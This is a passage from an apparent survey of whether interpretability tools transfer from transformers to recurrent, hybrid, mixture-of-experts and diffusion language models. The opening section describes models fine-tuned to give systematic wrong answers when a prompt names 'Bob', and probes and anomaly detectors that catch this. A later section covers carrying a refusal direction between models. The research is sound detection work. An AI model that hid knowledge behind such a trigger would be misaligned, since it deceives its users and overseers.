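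The truth probes did slightly better on Mamba than on BTLM, the transformer. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned 11 versions of each model to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could pick out the true answer on hard questions with Bob. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The six probing methods averaged 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. (The paper's summary lists 0.52 for one of the BTLM probes, but the 11 results in its appendix average 0.71.) On modular arithmetic and squaring, the probes averaged about 0.5 in both models. The models themselves scored only 0.59 on modular arithmetic even with Alice in the prompt, so there may have been little knowledge for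 a probe to find.

A related tool combines probe outputs from all layers to flag prompts on which the model behaves unusually, here the Bob prompts. It scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

Recurrent models can also be steered by changing their state, a method with no direct equivalent in a transformer. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages for the state and added it there, which changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining this with ordinary steering helped only slightly more than either alone, probably because changing the residual stream already alters the state. For ordinary steering, they added the vector at every token of the generated text. But because the state carries a change forward, a single change to RWKV's state just before its reply was enough to make it tell a story in French about a dog. They give several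 such examples but no success rate.

### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested tools that depend to different degrees on the transformer's layout. They compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size.

Activation patching, which locates the parts of a model that matter for an answer, transferred most easily. The researcher runs the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saves the internal states, then runs the same prompt with Pelé in place of Jordan. Copying one saved state into the second run may bring back the answer "basketball". The effect of that state is

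(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé),

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. A value of 1 means that the copied state restores the answer completely. Over 400 facts, the same two places mattered in Mamba as in transformers: the last token of the subject's name in early to middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers.

Mamba matched transformers less closely inside the layers. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the subject's name but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no separate MLPs, and none of the components that Sen Sharma and colleagues patched had a strong effect only at the subject's name. It was therefore unclear where in Mamba to apply a tool that edits MLPs.

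The editing tool, ROME, treats a weight matrix as a lookup table from keys to values. It changes the matrix just enough that, for example, the key for "Emmanuel Macron" returns a value that makes the model name England as his country. In transformers, it edits the second matrix of an MLP. A Mamba layer has three matrices it could edit: one that feeds the state mechanism, one that controls a gate, and one that produces the layer's output. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried all three in every layer on 2,000 facts. Each gave good results across a range of early and middle layers, and the output matrix worked best. Edits to the gate matrix suddenly failed in some middle layers, although the gate had looked like the closest counterpart of an MLP. The procedure therefore transferred, but choosing the matrix required a search because the analogy with transformers pointed to a less reliable one.

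A third tool uses a single linear map to approximate how a model gets from a subject to an answer, such as from a country to its capital. The map reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia. In both models it failed on facts with many possible answers.

Attention knockout was the hardest to adapt. In a transformer, a researcher can block one token from attending to another and see whether the answer changes. In Mamba, a short convolution and a nonlinear step mix tokens before they reach the state, so it is hard to remove one token's influence on just one later token. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to this mechanism with an average, which hides the token from all later ones. On 700 facts, hiding the subject did the most damage in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48, a pattern similar to that in GPT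 models. Unlike the original tool, the adapted one can't isolate what the last token of the prompt does, because hiding an earlier token also affects every token in between.

### New rules for relevance propagation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from a basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by its gradient, and looked for places in Mamba where the total relevance doesn't stay constant. They found three and wrote a new rule for each.

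The gate, which is the easiest case to follow, multiplies two numbers, say 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for the 2 is 3 and the gradient for the 3 is 2. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a relevance of 6, so the total is 12, double the output. Their rule treats half of the product as a constant, which gives each number a relevance of 3. In the state mechanism, the input affects both the content the model writes to the state and the factors that control writing, fading and reading. The new rule holds those factors fixed, so relevance flows only through the content. A similar rule applies to Mamba's activation function.

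They tested the heatmaps by deleting parts of the input in two orders, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. The score measures how much further the model's output falls in the first case, so higher is better. On Vim-S, an image classifier based on Mamba, their method scored 4.72. A straightforward application of existing propagation rules scored 2.55, Integrated Gradients, which needs no special rules, scored 1.22, and attention rollout scored 2.43. Rollout could run on Mamba because other researchers had shown how to rewrite the model's recurrence as implicit attention weights between pairs of tokens.

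The state rule matters by far the most. Dropping it alone reduced the score from 4.72 to 0.14, whereas dropping the gate rule reduced it to 4.02 and dropping the activation rule to 4.62. The 0.14 is lower than the 2.55 for the existing rules, so a partly adapted tool can do worse than an unadapted one. The scores depend on the scale of the model's output, so they don't show whether the heatmaps are as good as those for transformers.

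### Function vectors when the heads change

A function vector normally combines the average outputs of attention heads on prompts that contain examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) applied the method to transformers, two pure recurrent models and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They treated the heads of a recurrent layer as if they were attention heads, ranked all heads by their causal effect, and added the average outputs of the top 2% to 20% back to those heads. As a control, they did the same with random heads from outside the top 20%.

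On tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, this clearly improved the transformers, the original Mamba and the hybrids but barely changed Mamba-2. Yet replacing the outputs of the top heads with uninformative averages hurt Mamba-2 about as much as the other models. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that Mamba-2 uses these heads for something else, and suggest that each head may be too narrow to hold a whole task.

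Unsuitable settings could also explain the result. Except when steering whole layers, the experiments never steered more than 20% of the heads at once, and they didn't vary the steering strength. Function vectors for the transformer Mistral-7B kept improving until they included half of its heads, and Mamba-2 may need a similarly large share. "Head" also means different things in the two recurrent models. The original Mamba counts as having one head per layer, so steering 20% of its heads changes the full recurrent output of a fifth of its layers, whereas Mamba-2 has many narrow heads per layer. Steering whole layers avoids this mismatch, but the strength was still fixed.

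The results were clearer for the hybrids. Zamba2 alternates between recurrent and attention layers, while Hymba runs recurrent and attention heads side by side in every layer. In both models, most of the benefit from steering came from attention heads. Steering only Hymba's attention heads worked less well than steering both kinds, so its recurrent heads also contributed.

The method was much less useful on tasks that require understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech. Steering the recurrent heads of either hybrid lowered performance on these tasks, as did steering Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the transformers. The type of task can therefore matter as much as the architecture. Wang, Tse and Zhu could not control the models' training data, which may explain some of the differences.

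### How hybrids divide the work

*Who Asks, Who Answers* explains what an analyst would miss by studying only a hybrid's attention layers, as the function vector results alone might suggest doing. In each prompt, the model sees eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and must give the value of one key. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one ordinary softmax attention layer. By cutting the network off at different depths, the researchers found that the model first looks up the answer in layer 19, an attention layer.

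Removing the recurrent block just before that layer cut attention to the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy stayed at 100% only because later attention layers compensated, so accuracy alone would make the block look unimportant. In smaller models with less of this redundancy, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0% in Granite4.0-1B, a hybrid based on Mamba-2.

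To find out what the block does, the researchers took its output at the final token of a prompt that asked about one key and inserted it into a prompt that asked about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying only the block's recurrent state had the same effect. The state therefore holds what to look up, the block turns it into a query, and the attention layer does the lookup.

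Whether a researcher finds this mechanism depends on how much of the network they transplant at once. In Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any single layer of the block never changed the answer. In Granite4.0-1B, transplanting one layer changed it in 93% of cases. Someone who transplanted one layer at a time would have found the mechanism in Granite and concluded that Qwen lacked it. Model size also affects how much must be transplanted. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, no single block was enough, but transplanting several together redirected 98% of answers.

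Granite and Qwen blocks are partly interchangeable, even though their recurrent mechanisms differ. The researchers replaced Granite4.0-1B's block with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the models. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the block and 28% when they inserted the Qwen block with its recurrent mechanism switched off. Replacing a block of Qwen3.5-9B with two from a larger Granite model worked less well, with 46% accuracy compared with 35% when the block was removed. All the results come from one artificial lookup task, so it is unknown whether hybrids divide other work in the same way.

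### A dictionary for the state

A sparse autoencoder normally learns a dictionary of vectors, but a recurrent layer writes matrices to its state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) builds a version in which each dictionary entry is the product of one column and one row, the same form as Gated DeltaNet's writes. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, one head's state has 16,384 numbers, but each entry needs only 256.

Because the shapes match, Young could test entries directly. At a position where an entry was active, Young replaced the model's own write with the entry, let the model continue, and measured how far the final next-token probabilities moved from the originals. For comparison, Young deleted the write without replacing it, or inserted a random entry. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the learned entry disturbed the output less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions.

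Beating deletion is a fairly weak test. In layer 9, the typical disturbance was 0.40 with the entry and 1.09 with deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 the entry still caused more than 70% as much disturbance as deletion. The special shape may also be unnecessary on this model. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the flattened state, then reduced each entry to its closest column-times-row form. In layer 9, this ordinary version beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, and WriteSAE did so at 91.3%.

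The table shows how often WriteSAE's entries beat deletion on each model in the main tests, where 50% is chance.

| Model | Entry better than deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% |

The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is surprising because the model has the same kind of recurrent layer as the smaller Qwen model. Too little training is an unlikely cause, since the 4B model's dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's. Young concludes that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee dictionary entries that resemble individual writes, and proposes a new training objective. But the test covered only one head and reused the smaller model's settings, so another head or other settings might have worked.

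Other parts of the method transferred less well. Young derived a formula that predicts how a small addition to the state will change the score of a later token. In the head where Young developed it, the formula explained 98% of the variation, but on Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B it did worse than predicting the average. Young also used the formula to choose what to write into the state during text generation. For tokens that Qwen3.5-0.8B initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share of continuations containing the chosen token from 33% to 100%. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2.

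Young attributes part of the difference to the shape of each model's writes, and describes Mamba-2's as diagonal. This explanation is open to question, because standard Mamba-2 also adds the product of two vectors to a matrix. The formula's failure on Mamba-2 is easier to explain, since Young derived it from Gated DeltaNet's update rule.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Splitting a transformer's MLPs into many small experts could make the model easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that single experts specialise in narrow tasks, which would give analysts a natural unit to study. It also cites experiments on toy models in which features overlapped less as each token used a smaller share of the experts. These findings don't establish whether tools developed on ordinary (dense) transformers still work on such models. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), which analyses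 how both kinds of model store knowledge, notes that most mechanistic work has studied dense models after training.

The hybrid study offers one direct comparison between a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. In the dense Qwen3.5-27B, transplanting the relevant recurrent blocks together redirected 98% of answers, and removing them left accuracy at 100%. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, the transplant redirected 75% and removal cut accuracy to 34%. Transplanting worked on both models, but less reliably on the mixture-of-experts model. The two models also differ in depth and in their number of attention layers, so the gap may not come from the experts. A transplant may also change which experts are used in later layers, and the success rate doesn't separate this from the direct effect. This evidence is too limited to show how well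 existing tools transfer to mixture-of-experts models.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a text full of masked positions. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models for comparison. To adapt the method to diffusion models, they trained separate autoencoders for masked and unmasked positions and repeated any steering at each of the 30 generation steps.

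A standard check of an autoencoder's quality is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If predictions get only slightly worse, the reconstruction is normally faithful. But in Dream's early layers, the replacement improved predictions when only a few dictionary entries were active. An autoencoder that improves predictions isn't reproducing the model's activations exactly, so a low score on this check can't mean quite the same thing for both kinds of model.

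Wang, Jiang and colleagues also report that steering often worked better on the diffusion models. Their score measures how much the steered text expressed the intended concept, plus 0.3 times the relative improvement in fluency, which is usually negative because steering tends to make text less fluent. The table compares Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, using the better of Dream's two autoencoders for each score.

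| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, Dream | Overall score, Qwen | Overall score, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Up to layer 14, steering adds about the same amount of the concept to both models' text, and Dream's overall lead in the first three rows comes from fluency. Dream is clearly better only in the two deepest layers. At layer 27, its text became more fluent with steering, which may mean that the unsteered text wasn't very fluent.

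The comparison also favours Dream in two ways. The range of strengths was the same for both models, but Dream received the vector at every position in all 30 steps, so the total intervention was probably larger. Dream also had two autoencoders to choose from at each layer, while Qwen had one. The results show that sparse autoencoders can be useful on diffusion models, but are weaker evidence that diffusion models are easier to steer.

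## Do different architectures contain the same features and circuits?

Transformers and recurrent models trained on the same text seem to share many simple features, but they can perform the same task with different components. So when function vectors barely changed Mamba-2's behaviour, the tool may have missed the model's representation of the task, or the model may have had none of the right kind. Researchers can attribute the failure to the tool only if they have independent reason to expect the mechanism to be there.

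### The universality hypothesis

The usual reason to expect different architectures to contain the same features and circuits is the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states it as "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is a direction in a network's activations that responds to some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues had found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a border between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two features can be highly correlated and still differ. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs.

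Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the hypothesis into two. Strong universality claims that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality claims only that models follow common principles, which each model implements somewhat arbitrarily. They tested both on small networks trained to combine two elements of a finite group. One such task is addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can solve it by turning the inputs a and b into waves and scoring each candidate answer c by

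cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. The whole number k sets the frequency of the wave, and any k that isn't a multiple of 113 will do. A network usually adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Networks with different architectures all learned a general version of this algorithm. But the random seed affected which frequencies (or their counterparts in other groups) a network learned, how many it learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as good evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. If larger models behave the same way, rerunning a tool on a new model should succeed more often than searching the new model for the exact features found in the old one.

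### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, made the most careful comparison of features across language-model architectures. They chose a transformer, Pythia-160M, and a recurrent model, Mamba-130M, which share a training dataset and a tokenizer. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer, which gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Then they ran a million tokens of text through both models. The score of Pythia feature i is

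score(i) = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, wⱼ),

where vᵢ lists that feature's activations on all the tokens and wⱼ lists those of Mamba feature j. In other words, it is the feature's correlation with its best match among about 590,000 Mamba features.

Picking the best of so many candidates gives positive scores even by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search on random SAEs with the same size and sparsity, and found that chance alone would almost never give an average score above 0.196. To estimate how high the score could realistically go, they matched Pythia's features with those of another Pythia model, trained from a different seed, and with those of a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. The table gives the average scores and two checks that used another type of SAE (TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active) and larger models.

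| Pythia's features matched with | Main test | TopK SAEs | 2.8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.792 |
| SAEs on another Pythia of the same size | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.878 |

Mamba's average falls 0.319 short of a perfect match. Retraining the SAEs on the same model accounts for 0.194 of this shortfall. Changing to another Pythia model adds 0.081, and changing to Mamba adds only 0.044 more. The architecture therefore seems to explain only about a seventh of the shortfall, although these effects may not simply add and Mamba also differs from Pythia in depth. Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from Pythia's layer 5 usually had its match around Mamba's layer 10.

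The result depends heavily on which units are compared. When Wang and colleagues matched individual neurons instead of SAE features, the average was just 0.291, against 0.078 for the random baseline. Someone who had compared only neurons might have concluded that the two architectures have little in common.

High scores came mostly from simple features, such as detectors for a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Two models that process the same tokens will almost inevitably learn these, so their agreement is weak evidence about more complex processing. Abstract features are harder to judge because two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. RWKV matched Pythia less well, with averages of 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and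 0.49 in the other direction. Wang and colleagues suspected that the training of RWKV's SAEs might be responsible.

### SAEs disagree even about one model

SAEs that start from different random weights learn different features. To measure the difference, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only the random seed differed. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back into the activations. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

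By this standard the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other SAE responded to short strings inside longer words.

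So if a comparable test found that two architectures shared 42% of their features, that would not be evidence that they differ. The ceiling also depends on the SAE's design and training. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, rose with longer training, and was lower for TopK SAEs than for those trained with a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty had reported over 90% overlap on GPT-2.

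The features that fail to reappear may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the others. That is higher than in the Pythia test, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Most features reappeared in nearly all the SAEs or almost none. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Deleting the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

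As a group, though, the unstable features spanned nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. The SAEs seem to have learned different axes for the same region. A study that matches features one by one would count this as disagreement, whether it compares two seeds or two architectures. Better tools may raise the level of agreement such studies can detect. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the SAE's encoder with a separate search for the best sparse combination of features at each activation, and reports more consistent dictionaries on both language and vision models.

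### A figure of 99.98% that proves little

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a transformer. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does, and kept each Mamba feature's highest score.

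Every best score lay between 0.234 and 0.411. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their categories after seeing this range, and called a feature aligned if it scored above 0.35. All but three of the 12,288 features did. But 0.35 is not a close match. If two features fire equally often, a score of J means that each fires on a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the tokens on which the other fires. That fraction is 52% at the cut-off and 58% for the best pair in the study, far from the "virtually identical" geometry described in the paper's conclusion.

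It is also strange that no pair scored higher. The two models use the same tokenizer, so detectors for single tokens should match almost perfectly, as many did in the study by Wang and colleagues. This could happen if the Mamba features fire on a large share of all tokens. If one fires on 38% of tokens and a Pythia feature fires on nearly all of them, their overlap divided by their union is about 0.38, whatever the two features respond to. Nagaraj and colleagues report no firing rates, so readers can't check this. They also didn't measure a null distribution, though they recommend it for future work. Shuffling the order of one model's tokens and matching again would provide one. If the scores stayed near 0.38, they would reflect only how often the features fire.

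The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Pythia's larger dictionary gave each Mamba feature more chances of a good match, and Mamba's smaller one may have forced unrelated concepts into the same feature. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but still suggest that Mamba's limited memory explains why one of its features mixes web addresses, school grades and foreign words. Their suggestion rests on one pair of features, and the small dictionary explains the mixing at least as well.

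At the other extreme, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features transfer between architectures. Such a percentage, high or low, means little unless we also know how unrelated features and two SAEs trained on the same model would score on the same test.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) found essentially the same representation in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, all trained on sequences from simple random processes. In each architecture, linear probes found a map of what an ideal predictor would believe about the process after each symbol. As a null control, the study also probed networks with random weights. These did not contain the map, so the probes alone could not have produced it.

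### The same circuit in a different place

Induction is the best-studied test of whether circuits match across architectures. A transformer normally needs two layers to continue "A B … A" with "B". An attention head in one layer copies information about A to the position of B, and an induction head in a later layer uses that information to find B.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, looked for this circuit in seven architectures. They trained small models on lists of 32 key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, whose value the model had to supply. They then corrupted that key in the list, which ruined the answer, and restored the original activations at a single token between the first and second layers. If restoring the value token brings back the right answer, the model has stored the key there, as induction requires.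 If only restoring the final token does so, the model had already finished the lookup in its first layer. The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for the largest models of four architectures. Based is a hybrid of short convolutions and linear attention.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 5 | 100 | 4 |
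| Based | 99 | 7 | 99 | 7 |
| Mamba | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| DeltaNet | 85 | 1 | 1 | 85 |

Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction, but within a single layer, so a tool that searched for it between layers would find nothing. Their evidence comes from the short convolution inside each layer, which mixes each token with the three before it. Mamba could not learn the task without this convolution. Restoring the convolution's output showed that it carries the key's information forward, although that information reached the value token in only one of the trained models.

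Wang and colleagues traced where the information goes in the pretrained Mamba-130M by giving it random sequences of the form A B … A, replacing B in a second run, and copying the resulting internal values into the first run one path at a time. In an earlier version of the paper (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score of B by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none. Within layer 17, replacing the input at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at B itself changed the score by at most 0.01. A researcher who checked only B, the position that matters in a transformer, would therefore have missed the circuit. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba uses the token after B instead.

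Variants of the same architecture can also learn different circuits. When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's short convolutions, it still learned a second task, in which keys and values need not be adjacent. It then used two-layer induction, as a transformer does. All their models were tiny and trained only on these artificial tasks, but the agreement with Mamba-130M suggests that the convolution plays a similar role in models trained on ordinary text.

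*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gives another example of a pattern that appears in different parts of different architectures. It trained networks to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In recurrent networks, the hidden states for different strings merge during training once the network treats those strings alike. In the transformer, the merging appeared in the attention matrix but not clearly in the hidden states. In vision, *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* found that a few hundred features shared by two large models were typically enough to keep 89% to 98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in both. Each model may still have other features that the classification doesn't need.

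### What would make two circuits the same?

Wang and colleagues describe Mamba and transformers as using the same induction algorithm, while Arora and colleagues cite them as an example of architectures that reach similar accuracy through different mechanisms. The two groups mostly agree on the facts but differ on what counts as the same. Trott's five axes of correspondence help make this difference precise. The table illustrates them with heads that attend to the previous token.

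| Axis | What corresponds | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the job | Both models have heads that attend to the preceding token |
| Positional | the place in the network | The heads sit about halfway up both models |
| Developmental | the time of appearance | The heads appear after two billion training tokens in both |
| Relational | the links to other parts | The heads supply information to induction heads in both |
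| Configurational | the region of weight or activation space | The heads' weights lie in the same region in both |

Trott counts two circuits as the same only if they share a function, and uses the other axes to compare them further. By this standard, Mamba's induction circuit matches a transformer's in function. It differs in position, because the information is stored one token later, and in its relations, because one layer does what two layers do in a transformer.

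In the Pythia suite, these heads agreed more in timing than in position. For every head, Trott measured the average attention from each token to the one before it at 16 points in training. The growth of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes, though larger models developed it slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. Position varied even within the smallest model, where the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the prediction, so it is still an assumption that they even share a function.

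Trott argues that researchers would still need such comparisons even if automated tools could search each new model for its circuits, because they would need a vocabulary for describing how the results differ. They would also need to know which kind of correspondence each tool relies on. A search that tests what every component does needs only a functional match, provided it covers the right components. A recipe that always steers the middle layer also needs a positional match, which Trott's results suggest can fail between two seeds of the same model.

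## Can a tool fitted on one model be carried to another?

Researchers can often carry a direction or a probe from one transformer to another if they fit the map between the two models on prompts like those the tool works on. A map fitted on other prompts may carry only part of the tool's effect, or none. Nobody appears to have carried a tool between a transformer and a purely recurrent model.

Carrying a tool from one model to another could spare researchers the labelled examples that many tools need. It also tests whether the models share representations, and it differs from matching features by their activations because the tool has to work in the new model.

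### Fitting a map between two models

To carry a tool, a researcher runs both models on the same prompts, records each one's residual stream at a chosen layer, and fits a linear map that predicts the new model's vector y from the original model's vector x:

y ≈ xW + b.

The usual method is ridge regression, which picks the matrix W that minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of W's squared entries. This penalty keeps W small in directions the prompts give little information about.

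Adding a steering vector δ to an activation x changes the predicted activation in the new model from xW + b to xW + b + δW. The offset b cancels in the difference, so the carried vector is δW. A probe w turns an activation into a score, xw. Using it on the new model requires a second map V that translates the new model's activations y back into the original model's. The score is then yVw plus a constant, so the carried probe is Vw.

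A probe carried to another model can lose most of its advantage over chance if the wrong formula is used to transfer it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment into Gemma-3-12B from two other models. With the probe formula, the carried probes kept 86% to 91% of the advantage over chance that Gemma's own probes had, compared with at most 17% with the steering formula.

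Linear maps of this kind come from model stitching, in which researchers run the first layers of one network, translate the result, and finish the computation in another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of language models from the same family. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). The map therefore preserved what the small model had computed but could not supply what that model had missed. Stitching Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B worked less well, giving a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

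### A test on 110 pairs of models

The largest test is the one by Armstrong and colleagues, who used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Carrying tools from every model to every other gives 110 ordered pairs. They tested three tools:

- The refusal direction, built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.
- A correctness direction, which is the average activation on right answers minus the average on wrong ones, over 50 labelled multiple-choice questions. The tool picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along this direction.
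- A sentiment probe, built in the same way from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

Their main measure is recovery, the carried tool's effect as a share of the effect of the new model's own tool:

recovery = (E_carried − E_none) / (E_own − E_none).

For refusal, E is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses. If it refuses 2% without steering, 52% with its own direction and 29% with the carried one, recovery is (29 − 2)/(52 − 2), or 54%. For correctness, E is accuracy, and E_none is the accuracy of choosing answers by the model's own probabilities. For sentiment, Armstrong and colleagues reported accuracy instead of recovery, because the ratio becomes unstable when a model's own probe is close to chance. They left out models on which the tool itself didn't work.

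They fitted the map on different sets of prompts. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine datasets. Another version added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool deals with, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal. The table gives percentage recovery for the first three tests and accuracy for sentiment, where the models' own probes averaged 89.5%. ARC is a set of science questions.

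| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Task prompts only | 101 | 87 | 99 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
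| Control: random direction carried by the general map | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |
| Control: random direction in the new model | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |

The controls recovered at most 1% of induced refusal, so the carried direction did not work simply by disturbing the model. The large negative numbers on ARC are unsurprising because the models' own probabilities already choose the right answer more than half the time, while choosing with a random direction is close to guessing.

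Some of the averages are uncertain. Resampling whole models gives the 54% average a 95% interval of 37% to 70%, and the interval for the 16% average on ARC includes zero. The 102% figure applies to one steering strength per model. In the one run that measured the whole range of strengths, the figure was 95%, so the 102% doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones.

A few task prompts were enough for refusal. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the general map raised average recovery to 102%, and 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%. The ARC direction needed more examples. Recovery was 43% after adding the answers to 10 questions from each dataset and 88% after adding the answers to 200.

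Model family and size mattered little for refusal once the map included task prompts. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. On ARC, however, the two smallest source models did poorly on some targets, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters averaged 86% or more.

Whether carrying a tool to another model saves work depends on the tool. A new refusal direction built from the same 32 instructions recovered 97%, so there is little reason to carry one over. Carrying is more useful for the sentiment probe. With only ten unlabelled reviews added to the general map, the carried probe was 9 points more accurate than a new probe built from ten labelled ones. Carrying over the ARC direction helped as much as about 25 labelled questions in the new model.

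### The coverage score

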